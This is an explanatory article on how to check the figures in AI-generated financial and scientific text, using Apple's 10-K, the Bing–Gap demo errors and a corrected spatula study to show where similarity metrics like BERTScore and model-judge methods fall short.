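# Checking the Numbers in AI-Generated Financial and Scientific Text

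## Why one wrong number can change what a text says

Checking the numbers in AI-generated text means finding out whether they match the records behind them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft earnings summaries, answer questions about company accounts and write research papers. Their prose is usually fluent, which makes a wrong figure hard to spot. According to *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026), a plausible financial answer can rest on the wrong year, scale, sign, metric definition or source fact.

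Researchers disagree about how to catch such errors. Some score a text by how closely it resembles one written by a person. Others ask a second language model to judge it, or trust only expert readers. Still others recompute each figure from the data a company has filed, or link every number to a data record before anyone reads the text. A sentence from Apple's accounts shows the difficulty these methods face.

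### One sentence and five ways to break it

The sentence "Operating expenses rose 8.2% to $62,151 million" describes Apple's fiscal year 2025, which ended on 27 September. Apple's *2025 Form 10-K* (2025) lists $34,550 million of research and development expense and $27,601 million of selling, general and administrative expense, which add up to $62,151 million. The total a year earlier was $57,467 million, so expenses rose by $4,684 million, or 8.15%, which rounds to 8.2%. Apple's table shows the change only as 8%, so a writer has to calculate the 8.2%.

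One small edit is enough to make the sentence false.

| Edit | Altered sentence | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Transposed digits | Operating expenses rose 8.2% to $61,251 million. | The total is $900 million too low. |
| Wrong unit | Operating expenses rose 8.2% to $62,151 billion. | The total is a thousand times too large, about 149 times Apple's sales. |
| Wrong period | Operating expenses rose 8.2% to $57,467 million. | This is the total for fiscal 2024. |
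| Wrong concept | Operating expenses rose 8.2% to $27,601 million. | This is selling, general and administrative expense alone. |
| Wrong direction | Operating expenses fell 8.2% to $62,151 million. | Expenses rose. |

A program that only searched Apple's expense table for the digits would catch the first edit and miss the other four. The figures 57,467 and 27,601 appear in the same table as the right answer, and the sentences with "billion" and "fell" contain no wrong digits. Human readers have different weaknesses. Anyone who knows roughly how large Apple is will see that $62,151 billion is wrong, but $27,601 million looks reasonable.

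The error would also make later calculations wrong. Apple's gross margin was $195,201 million, and subtracting the true operating expenses leaves operating income of $133,050 million. An analyst who subtracted $27,601 million instead would get $167,600 million, about 26% too much, and nothing in the spreadsheet would look wrong.

### The parts of a numerical claim

A numerical claim gives a figure for a stated entity, concept, period, unit and scope. In the Apple sentence, the entity is Apple Inc., the concept is total operating expenses, the period is fiscal 2025, the unit is millions of US dollars and the scope is the whole company. Scope is easy to overlook. Apple's net sales were $416,161 million worldwide and $178,353 million in its Americas segment, so giving the second figure as "Apple's sales" would be wrong even though the year, unit and digits were right. A figure's binding is its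 link to these five things. Four of the edits above keep a real figure from the accounts but make its binding or the verb beside it wrong.

The sentence also contains two claims. The $62,151 million is a level, which a reader can look up. The 8.2% is a change, which depends on two levels and a formula, so a writer can get the level right and the change wrong.

Such a claim can be checked against its source or against a reference text. The source is the filing, table, dataset or experiment log that the text should report. A reference text is a summary that a person has written as a model of a good answer. Researchers who build text-generating systems have long compared outputs with reference texts, because a program can do this quickly for thousands of examples. But a text can closely resemble the reference and still be wrong. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took two sentences,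 one reporting a 2% revenue increase and the other a 20% increase, and computed their similarity with BERTScore, a common measure that compares the words of two texts by their meaning in context. The score was 0.97, and a checker would need the source to tell which figure is right. A correct summary can also look quite unlike the reference if it is worded differently.

### Company filings and XBRL

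The source for the Apple sentence is a Form 10-K, the annual report that most US public companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Item 7 contains management's discussion of the year, and Item 8 contains the audited financial statements. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify that the report is accurate. *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, by the SEC's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy, notes that the SEC does not vouch for the report's accuracy. Checking a text against the filing can therefore show only that the text agrees with what the company reported.

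Companies must also make their financial statements readable by programs. They use XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), which attaches labels to each reported figure. XBRL International's *XBRL Essentials* gives the example of Acme Inc. making a profit of $10m in 2013. In XBRL this becomes a "fact" that attaches the value 10m to the concept "Profit", with dollars as the unit, 2013 as the period and Acme Inc. as the entity. A numerical claim has nearly the same parts, which makes XBRL very useful for checking one.

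Inline XBRL, the current version, puts the labels inside the document that people read. The SEC's *Inline XBRL* page explains that a reader can click on a figure to see its definition and reporting period. Apple filed its 10-K in this form on 31 October 2025, according to the filing index for the SEC's *Form 10-K* (2025) record.

Two rules in the SEC's *XBRL Glossary of Terms* (2024) apply to the Apple sentence. Companies must enter values in full, so the total appears as 62,151,000,000, and a program does not have to infer from a table heading whether 62,151 means millions or billions. Companies can also record which items add up to a total, as the two kinds of expense do here. To get the 8.2%, however, a program has to retrieve the totals for both years and do the division.

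### Counting a check's mistakes

A check can fail in two directions. A false accept is a wrong claim that the check lets through. A false alarm is a correct claim, or a clean document, that the check flags as wrong. Suppose that a report contains 200 figures, of which 10 are wrong, and that a check produces these invented results:

| | Flagged as error | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures | 8 | 2 (false accepts) | 10 |
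| Correct figures | 4 (false alarms) | 186 | 190 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the check finds, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of the check's positive verdicts that are right, so it depends on which verdict counts as positive. It is 67% (8 out of 12) if flagging an error counts as positive, and about 99% (186 out of 188) if accepting a figure does.

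The second number makes the check look better than it is, because most of the figures were right to begin with. A check that accepted all 200 would still have a precision of 95% on its "accept" verdicts, yet it would find no errors. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which verdict it describes and how common errors were. Some checks also abstain when they lack the facts or the formula to reach a verdict. Precision excludes these abstentions, so a check that abstains often can have very high precision while leaving many figures unchecked.

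### Why long reports are rarely free of errors

An accuracy of 99% sounds high, and for a single answer it is. But an earnings report may contain hundreds of figures. If each of 200 figures is right with probability 0.99, and the errors are independent, the probability that all of them are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times:

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134

About 13% of such reports would have no errors, and the average report would have two. For a report to have a 95% chance of containing no errors, the writer could get only about one figure in 3,900 wrong.

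Current models can get more than 99% of answers right on some tasks. Hall and colleagues built 600 questions from the 10-K filings of 28 US companies. In each, they blanked out a total in a financial table, such as Apple's operating expenses, and asked a model to work it out from the remaining lines. By their count, GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, answered 597 of the 600 correctly (99.5%). At that rate, about 37% of reports with 200 figures would contain no wrong figures. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, got 92 of the same questions wrong, and at that rate practically no long report would be free of errors.

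The assumption that errors are independent may not hold. A model that misreads the heading "in millions" may get a whole table wrong, and a model that reads the wrong column will make the same mistake in every row. When errors cluster like this, the same error rate leaves more reports with no errors and a few with many. In the extreme case, where each report is either entirely right or entirely wrong, 99% of reports would have no errors. Real reports probably fall somewhere in between, so the 13% is best read as a warning about how quickly small risks add up.

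If a check caught 90% of errors and an editor corrected them, the error rate would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the share of error-free reports would rise from 13% to about 82%. But false alarms also accumulate across a report. If the check wrongly flags 2% of correct figures, again independently, a flawless report with 200 figures has a 98% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Bing and the Gap results

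In February 2023, Microsoft publicly demonstrated a new chatbot in its search engine, Bing. *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023) recounts how Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, asked the chatbot for the "key takeaways" from the latest earnings report of the clothing company Gap. The chatbot produced a list of figures. Days later, Dmitri Brereton, an independent AI researcher, compared the list with the report and published the errors in a blog post, archived in the AI Incident Database as *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023).

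The source was a press release that Gap Inc. (2022) issued on 17 November 2022. It gives many results twice, once as reported and once "adjusted" to leave out unusual items. The last row uses basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

| Measure | Bing's answer | Gap, as reported | Gap, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 37.4%, labelled "adjusted" | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Operating margin | 5.9%, labelled "adjusted" | 4.6% | 3.9% |
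| Diluted earnings per share | $0.42, labelled "adjusted" | $0.77 | $0.71 |
| Fall in merchandise margin | 370 basis points | 480 basis points | 370 basis points |

The gross margin error uses a real figure for the wrong concept. The operating margin and earnings per share errors are worse, since neither 5.9% nor $0.42 appears anywhere in the release. A 5.9% margin on Gap's quarterly sales of $4.04 billion would mean operating income of about $238 million, but adjusted operating income was $156 million.

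Bing's answer also got the direction of sales wrong. It listed growth "in the low double digits" as Gap's forecast for the full year, but Gap had actually forecast that fourth-quarter sales could fall by a mid-single-digit percentage. The first line of the answer, on net sales, was correct, which can only have made the rest more convincing.

Brereton also raised a false alarm, as defined above, when he marked Bing's 370 as an error. He wrote that the merchandise margin had fallen by 480 basis points after adjustment, but in Gap's release 480 is the reported figure and 370 is the adjusted one. The mistake does not affect his main findings, but it shows how easily a person can confuse two neighbouring figures, even when looking for that kind of error.

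Microsoft replied that it expected mistakes during the preview and that feedback would help improve the models. Models have become far more accurate since then, as the results for GPT-5.5 show. The demonstration is still useful because anyone can compare the answer with its source, line by line.

### A missing zero in a study of kitchen utensils

People also make these errors without AI. In 2024 the journal Chemosphere published a study of flame retardants in black plastic household goods, some of which contain plastic recycled from electronics. The study estimated that a person using contaminated kitchen utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms a day of one such chemical, BDE-209. The US reference dose, a daily amount unlikely to carry any health risk, is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. For a 60-kilogram adult, the study calculated a limit of 42,000 nanograms a day and concluded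 that the intake "would approach" it.

But 7,000 times 60 is 420,000. Joe Schwarcz, who directs McGill University's Office for Science and Society, noticed the missing zero and explained it in the office's *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?*. With the zero restored, the estimated intake fell from an alarming 83% of the reference dose to a reassuring 8%. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024) corrected the figure in *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* and rewrote the sentence to say the intake was "an order of magnitude lower" than the reference dose.

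Megan Liu, the lead author, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the error did not affect the study's findings or recommendations. Her claim has some merit, because the study tested whether such products contain flame retardants, and those measurements did not depend on the multiplication. But the comparison with the safe dose was what mattered to a reader deciding whether to throw out a spatula. Accountants face the same question when they assess materiality, which is whether an error would matter to a reasonable investor.

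The corrected paper still contained a wrong number. In September 2025, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder reported in a second *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* that they had misinterpreted the formula behind the 34,700 nanograms. The right estimate was 7,900 nanograms, or about 2% of the reference dose. Readers could have found the first error by doing arithmetic with two numbers in the paper, but to find the second they had to go back to the 2018 cooking experiments that the formula came from and work out how to apply it.

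## Scoring a text by its similarity to a reference

To test a text-generating system, researchers use a program to score how similar each output is to a reference text, typically from 0 to 1. The system's overall score is the average over many outputs. The best-known scoring methods come from machine translation and summarisation, where one source can have many good translations or summaries, but researchers now use them on financial text too.

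### The case for similarity scores

The main advantage of scoring a text by its similarity to a reference is that it is cheaper and faster than a study with human participants. *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (Reiter and Belz, 2009) describes a 20-month, £75,000 trial of computer-written letters meant to help smokers quit. More typical human studies cost about £20,000 and took six months. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) scored 2,998 translated sentences in 15.6 seconds on one graphics card. The result is also repeatable, so a developer can rerun the test after every change to a system.

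Average similarity scores can rank systems very well. Zhang and colleagues compared 16 German-to-English translation systems and found that the systems' average BERTScores correlated almost perfectly with human ratings (0.999, where 1 is perfect). The correlation for BLEU, an older and simpler measure, was 0.971. Agreement was much weaker for single sentences, at 0.55 for BERTScore and 0.42 for BLEU, although these figures use a different correlation measure. Similarity scores are therefore much more useful for choosing between translation systems than for checking whether one sentence is right, and even then a score that misses wrong numbers may rank the wrong system higher.

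Someone also has to write the reference texts. Reiter and Belz estimated that a clinician would need two to three months to write 100 reference summaries of intensive-care data. References can also be wrong. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined the human reference translations from three years of WMT, an annual translation contest. Annotators had marked errors in 19% to 87% of the segments, depending on the language pair. If a reference wrongly gave Apple's operating expenses as $61,251 million, a text with the right total would lose points. Similarity scores can help test a system in advance, but they cannot check its summary of results that came out minutes ago, because that summary has no reference.

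### ROUGE and BLEU

ROUGE and BLEU count the words, or short runs of words, that two texts share. ROUGE mainly measures recall, the share of the reference that appears in the generated text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives formulas for three versions. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. BLEU measures precision, the share of the generated text that appears in the reference. It usually combines the results for runs of one to four words and lowers the score of very short texts.

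Suppose that the reference is "Operating expenses rose 8.2% to $62,151 million." Splitting it at the spaces gives seven words and six pairs.

| Generated text | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating expenses rose 8.2% to $61,251 million. | No | 6/7 = 86% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Operating expenses fell 8.2% to $62,151 million. | No | 6/7 = 86% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Opex climbed 8.2% to $62.151 billion. | Yes | 2/7 = 29% | 1/6 = 17% |

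The only correct text gets by far the lowest score. ROUGE-1 also ignores word order, so a summary that swapped Apple's research expense with its administrative expense would still score 100%. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) confirms this on financial summaries, where swapping neighbouring words left the ROUGE-1 scores unchanged.

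Reiter and Belz had already found signs of the problem in weather forecasts. They asked 14 people with experience of reading forecasts for offshore oil rigs to rate the clarity and accuracy of wind forecasts written by six computer systems and a group of professional forecasters. Three meteorologists then wrote reference forecasts from the same data, and the researchers computed five similarity scores. NIST, a variant of BLEU, correlated best with clarity, at 0.70. All five scores correlated negatively with accuracy, from −0.12 to −0.38, but none of these correlations was statistically significant. One system that filled in simple templates came second on accuracy but last on every similarity score.

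These correlations are rough because they are based on only seven sets of texts. The readers' "accuracy" rating also covered whether the content was appropriate, so a low rating did not necessarily mean that a text had wrong numbers. Reiter and Belz pointed to a 2005 study of paraphrases by Stent, Marge and Singhai, in which the scores tracked whether the content was adequate but not whether the text was fluent, almost the reverse of the forecast study's result. The 2005 study used the original sentence as the only reference, which may have favoured paraphrases that changed little. The forecast study is best read as an early warning that a well-written text can score well even when its content is bad.

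### How BERTScore works

Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to recognise paraphrases. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares more words with the reference.

BERTScore splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model such as BERT then turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. Tokens with similar uses tend to get similar embeddings. BERTScore measures the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

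Each token in the reference is then matched to the most similar token in the generated text, and the average of these best matches is the recall. Doing the same from the generated text to the reference gives the precision. If the reference has m tokens with embeddings x₁ to xₘ, and the generated text has n tokens with embeddings y₁ to yₙ, the formulas are:

Recall: R = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

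Precision: P = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

BERTScore: F = 2PR / (P + R)

A user can also give rare tokens more weight. Each token's weight is then −log(s), where s is the share of reference texts that contain it, and the score is a weighted average instead of a simple one. Zhang and colleagues found that this weighting helped with image captions but made little consistent difference in translation.

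BERTScore was better than BLEU at telling true paraphrases from false ones. Zhang and colleagues tested both on pairs of questions with nearly the same words, some of which meant different things, as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" do. BLEU scored 0.53 and BERTScore scored 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But their main tests used translations and image captions, and none looked at wrong numbers separately.

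### How a long text hides a wrong number

The averaging step explains much of the difficulty. Suppose that a text has 100 tokens, that one of them is a wrong number with a best match of 0.6, and that the other 99 match perfectly. The score is:

(99 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.996

The same error in a seven-token sentence would give 0.943, and in a 1,000-token report it would give 0.9996. The longer the text, the less a wrong number costs. A harmless synonym with a match of 0.6 would cost exactly as much, so a text with two such synonyms would score lower than a text with one false figure. (In practice the neighbouring tokens also change slightly, because their embeddings depend on context.)

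Giving rare tokens extra weight helps only a little. If the wrong number counted five times as much as any other token, the score would fall to 102/104, or 0.981. Many numbers also would not get that weight, because the program often splits them into short, common pieces.

Words that qualify a figure are just as easy to lose. El-Haj (2026), in *Arabic Financial NLP*, imagines a company that expects profit to improve "if demand stabilises". Translating "if" as "as" turns the condition into an assumption but leaves almost all of the sentence the same.

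Raw BERTScores can be misleading, since even unrelated sentences often score well above zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version, which sets the average score of randomly paired sentences to zero. If that average were 0.85, a raw score of 0.97 would become 0.80. But rescaling stretches all the scores equally, so it cannot change which of two texts scores higher or distinguish a wrong number from a harmless synonym.

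### Testing BERTScore on financial numbers

Translation researchers were the first to notice that similarity scores can overlook wrong numbers. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) studied COMET, a score trained on human ratings of translations. They generated many translations of each sentence and used COMET to choose the one most similar to the rest. Some of the chosen translations had wrong numbers and names, because COMET barely penalises these errors. Training COMET on additional artificial examples did not fully fix the problem.

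In 2025, Huang and colleagues published FinNuE, the dataset behind the comparison of a 2% and a 20% revenue increase described earlier. They collected 9,227 sentences from financial social media posts, news articles and the 10-K filings of 55 large US companies, then changed the numbers in two ways. Random edits moved a figure up or down, often by as much as 100%. Rule-based edits made specific changes, such as adding a decimal place, multiplying by ten or rewriting a duration in another unit. A language model then removed implausible results, leaving 14,651 sets of random edits and 23,730 sets of rule-based edits.

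Huang and colleagues ran three tests:

- **Triplet:** From the edited versions of a sentence, take the one whose number is closest to the original and the one whose number is farthest away. The closest should get the higher BERTScore.
- **Listwise:** Rank all the edited versions by BERTScore and compare the result with their ranking by numerical distance. Kendall's tau measures the agreement, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).
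- **Cross-pair:** Take two different sentences, each with one edited version. The pair with the smaller numerical change should get the higher BERTScore.

They computed BERTScore with two language models: the standard small version of BERT, and FinBERT, a version with further training on financial documents.

| Test | Guessing | Random edits: BERT | Random edits: FinBERT | Rule-based edits: BERT | Rule-based edits: FinBERT |
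|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet (accuracy) | 50% | 92.1% | 91.9% | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| Listwise (Kendall's tau) | 0 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Cross-pair (accuracy) | 50% | 67.3% | 67.7% | 48.2% | 48.6% |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.54 means that BERTScore orders about 77% of pairs correctly, and a tau of 0.34 means about 67%. Financial training made almost no difference.

In one example from the paper, two sentences whose figures differ tenfold get a higher similarity score than two that differ only by rounding. "Revenue increased by 3.56%" and "Revenue increased by 4%" score 0.9639, while "Revenue increased by 4%" and "Revenue increased by 40%" score 0.9764.

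### Split digits and greedy matching

Huang and colleagues give two causes. First, the program splits 3.56 into "3", "." and "56", so no single token represents the value. Second, it uses greedy matching, which pairs each token with its most similar counterpart, and "4" is a close match for "40".

Splitting numbers into tokens explains the odd example quite well. The 3.56% sentence has two more tokens than the 4% sentence, and those extra tokens have no close match in the other sentence, which lowers the score. The 4% and 40% sentences have the same number of tokens. The score therefore partly reflects how a number is written.

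The case against greedy matching is weaker in this example. Every other word in the 4% and 40% sentences has an identical partner, so a stricter method that allowed each token only one partner would also pair "4" with "40". The score stays high because the two embeddings are similar. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a reason: a language model starts with a separate embedding for each number token, and nothing guarantees that the one for 10 lies between those for 9 and 11. Greedy matching is more likely to do harm when two figures are swapped, because each can then match the identical figure in the wrong position.

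### Weaknesses in the FinNuE tests

BERTScore usually gives a lower score when a number gets worse, but often only slightly lower. It gets 92% of the random triplets right, so Huang and colleagues go too far in concluding that it "largely ignores numerical magnitude". The small differences in score may be the larger fault for a checker, because a program that flags errors needs a cut-off, and one strict enough to catch a tenfold error that scores 0.97 would also reject many correct paraphrases. FinNuE does not test this, because its sentences differ only in their numbers.

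The near-random cross-pair result is also hard to interpret, because the tests use the absolute difference between numbers as written. The paper gives both "15%" and "15M" a value of 15. If one sentence changes $3 billion to $4 billion and another changes $110 million to $115 million, the differences are 1 and 5, so the tests treat the first change as smaller. But the first change is 200 times larger in dollars, and also larger as a percentage (33% against 4.5%). A score that treated the first change as larger would fail the test.

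Some of the rule-based edits do not change the amount. One rule rewrites 110 million as 0.11 billion, which is a difference of 109.89 under the distance formula. This mistake can affect only the cross-pair test, because each sentence gets only one edit of this kind and so has no closest and farthest versions to compare. Another rule, which converts durations, can affect all three tests. It turns "1 week" into "7 days" or "1 month", and under the formula the correct conversion is 6 away from the original while the wrong one is 0 away. The paper describes no step that converts units before measuring the distance. Some apparent failures on rule-based edits may therefore be correct answers, so the results for random edits are more trustworthy.

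The choice of language models also matters. The two used in FinNuE were small, and Zhang and colleagues had recommended a larger one, the 24-layer RoBERTa, for English text. *Budget-Aware Routing for Long Clinical Text* (2026) computes BERTScore with a still larger model, DeBERTa-xlarge. FinNuE's results don't show how often BERTScore fails with these larger models.

### Wrong names and harmless synonyms

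In *Auditing the Evaluators*, Masid, Assis and colleagues (2026) make the comparison that FinNuE lacks, but for names rather than numbers. They took 72 Portuguese market commentaries by financial analysts, damaged them in seven ways and scored each damaged text against the original. Three of the seven kinds of damage are enough to show the pattern.

| Change | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
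| Company names replaced with other names | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Typing errors added | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

A commentary about the wrong company scored much higher than one with different wording, so any cut-off that rejected the first would also reject the second.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the scores, because the automatic synonyms were sometimes bad and the name replacements may have changed fewer words. For example, the program replaced the company name Vale, which is also the Portuguese word for "valley", with "Baixada", a word for low-lying land. Still, the results would probably be similar for wrong figures, which, like wrong names, take up very little of the text. The *Comparative Study* of financial summaries found a similar weakness. When its researchers dropped, replaced or swapped words, BERTScore identified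 the damaged summary with only 60% accuracy.

Newer scores may do better. Kim and colleagues replaced names in reference translations and checked whether the scores of an unchanged translation fell, as they should. BERTScore rose in 95% of cases, but XCOMET and MetricX, two recent scores trained on human ratings, rose in only 27% and 23%. These figures need caution because the translations also gained an average of 43 points out of 100 on chrF, a score that counts shared runs of characters. Wrong names in a reference should not make a translation resemble it more, so the altered references probably differed in some other way too.

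### Do newer embeddings handle numbers better?

If the embeddings cause the problem, better language models might fix it. The evidence so far is mixed, and it comes mostly from models that produce one embedding for a whole sentence, whereas BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual tokens.

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions, such as "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?" Each had two answers that differed only in the number, for example 220 and 180. A model passed if its embedding of the question was closer to the right answer than to the wrong one. The 13 models averaged 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Embeddings from large language models averaged 56%, compared with 51% for older and smaller models. Fin-E5, a model with extra financial training, did not clearly beat the model it was built from.

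Scores depended heavily on the number's format. One large model reached 74% on numbers such as 0.8, but all 13 models scored between 48.6% and 53.3% on four-digit numbers with a comma, such as 3,035. Most figures in company accounts look like the second kind. Writing numbers out as words helped most models slightly, which suggests that split digits are only part of the problem.

The surrounding sentence also makes different numbers harder to tell apart. Deng and colleagues wrote 1,000 versions of a sentence about a shareholding, changing only the number, and found that neighbouring versions had similarities close to 1. The bare numbers were easier to distinguish. *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) describes the same effect in a trading system that looks up similar past situations. The similarities between embeddings of its written reports were nearly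 all 0.90 to 0.91, whatever the market was doing. Searching by the market indicators themselves made the system's decisions 2% to 10% more accurate.

Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 embedding models on physical measurements, where the correct order is known. They checked whether each model placed "2 metres" closer to "2.5 metres" than to "7 metres", and did the same for mass, volume and time. The best model reached a Kendall's tau of 0.50, and the average was 0.36. In two widely used models, "2.5 metres" was more similar to "7.5 metres" than to "3 metres", apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" both contain ".5". Newer and larger models were not clearly better. The largest of three Qwen3 models scored lowest, and the older LaBSE scored higher than all three.

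The advantage Deng and colleagues found for large language models therefore looks modest and may depend on the task. Neither study tested BERTScore with a modern large model, so using one might still improve it.

The models do contain some information about a number's size. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) shows that a simple formula can estimate a number's magnitude from the internal states of Mistral-7B, a mid-sized language model. On numbers from scientific papers, the typical error was 19%. That may be accurate enough to tell millions from billions. For Apple's operating expenses, however, a 19% error would be nearly $12 billion, far more than the $0.9 billion error caused by the transposed digits in $61,251 million.

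### Building number-aware scores

Huang and colleagues suggest three repairs: keep each number whole, train embeddings to reflect its size, or combine embeddings with a direct comparison of the numbers. Other researchers have built parts of the first two for different purposes. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) puts a special token before each number and computes its embedding from the value, so that the model receives 14 as a quantity as well as the digits 1 and 4. *NumColBERT* (2026) trains a search engine to handle queries such as "companies with revenue above 1 billion USD". It splits the condition into a unit, a value and a comparison, and moves documents that meet the condition closer to the query. Its training method might also work for BERTScore, since both match each token to its best partner. But *NumColBERT* is designed to find documents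 that meet a condition, and revenues of $2 billion and $2.1 billion both meet this one, whereas a checker has to determine which figure is correct.

Better embeddings would also not remove the averaging. Even if a wrong number had a similarity of zero to the right one, it would lower the score of a 100-token text only to 0.99. The third repair, comparing figures directly, avoids this because it can reject a text for a single wrong figure. But a program must first work out each figure's binding, and once it can do that, it can look up the figure in the source and no longer needs a reference text. Some metrics already do part of this by counting how many of a text's figures appear in the source.

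## Asking a language model to judge the numbers

Language models are good at working out what a figure refers to from the sentence around it, so many developers ask a second model, called a model judge, whether the generated text is correct. Hall and colleagues use a model judge as a baseline for their own checking method, VeriFin.

### The case for model judges

A model judge needs no reference text. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a review of the field, describes how a developer writes the criteria into an instruction, and the judge then scores an answer, picks the better of two or works through a checklist. A judge that has the filing can therefore assess a summary of results published minutes ago. It can also mark "Opex climbed 8.2% to $62.151 billion" as correct, although ROUGE scored that sentence far below two false ones.

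Judges also give reasons. An editor who reads "$57,467 million is the total for fiscal 2024" knows what to fix, but can't tell that from a similarity score of 0.97. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, add that a financial answer can be correct but incomplete, or fluent but poorly supported, and that a judge can rate these qualities separately.

Yu reports correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between GPT-4's judgements and human preferences on chatbot benchmarks. These correlations are weaker evidence for using GPT-4 to check numbers than they look, because people can prefer an answer that has a wrong number in it.

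A developer can also replace the judge whenever a better model appears. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) planted 346 wrong numbers in text passing through a chain of language models and counted how many each model detected at the first stage. Llama 3 70B, the oldest of the four models, detected 49% of the wrong dollar amounts. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 70%, DeepSeek-V3.2 71% and Qwen3.5 86%. Wrong percentages were easier to detect, and the three newer models found 96% to 98% of them. These figures measure only recall, so a model that flagged every number would score 100%.

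### From a sentence to a verdict

The procedure usually has five steps, shown here for the Apple sentence. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) uses the first four to check long factual answers, with web search for evidence.

1. Split the text into single claims: "Operating expenses were $62,151 million" and "Operating expenses rose 8.2%".
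2. Add what each claim leaves out. The second becomes "Apple's total operating expenses were 8.2% higher in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2024".
3. Find the evidence. Here it is Apple's expense table for both years, with the column dates and the heading "in millions".
4. Ask the judge whether the evidence supports or contradicts each claim, and let it abstain if the evidence is missing.
5. Combine the verdicts. If either claim is wrong, so is the sentence.

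Averaging the verdicts in the last step would hide one false claim in a long report, as averaging does in BERTScore. Listing the contradicted claims is more useful.

A checklist of likely errors can make the fourth step more precise. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test of answers drawn from SEC filings, has labels for wrong units, wrong periods, wrong metrics, rounding mistakes and faulty calculations. The first three match three of the five false versions of the Apple sentence.

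Developers often run the same judge several times because its answers vary. Suppose a judge catches 80% of wrong figures and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones, and that three runs are independent. Rejecting every figure flagged at least once catches 99% of wrong figures, but also rejects 14% of correct ones. Requiring at least two flags catches 90% of wrong figures and rejects under 1% of correct ones. Real gains are smaller, since a model that misreads a table once is likely to misread it again.

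### What a judge must see

The evidence step may matter more than the choice of judge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested this in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a study published in October by their company, Hosho. They had three models judge 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of statements that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Each model judged every claim twice, once without the document and once with it.

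The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Switching judges made much less difference than supplying the document, even though Claude Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

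In one example from the study, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that its sources did not give the answer. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the sources, it pointed to a passage that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The same would happen with most of the false Apple sentences, because nothing in "Operating expenses rose 8.2% to $57,467 million" shows that the total is from the wrong year.

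The judges were still unreliable when they had the document. The study's main judge flagged 15% of the supported claims, down from 43% without the document. At a 15% rate, a report with 200 correct figures would produce about 30 false alarms.

Extra material can also make a judge worse. In a test on news summaries by Kumar and colleagues, giving the judge the article raised its balanced accuracy from 0.565 to 0.769, but adding a correct, human-written summary lowered it to 0.618. The precision of the judge's "error" verdicts fell from 74% to 58%, erasing 82% of the gain from the article. They think the judge treated true sentences as unsupported when the human summary left them out.

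On questions with a single right answer, however, a reference answer helped the judge more than the background material did. Apple's total operating expenses, for example, have one right value, so supplying it would probably help, but a reference summary of Apple's results that omitted operating expenses might do harm.

A judge can also work from part of the document. In one test, a judge given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, kept 98% of its full-document recall. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Company accounts may be harder to shorten this way, because a row of figures means little without its column dates and units, which can be far away in the text.

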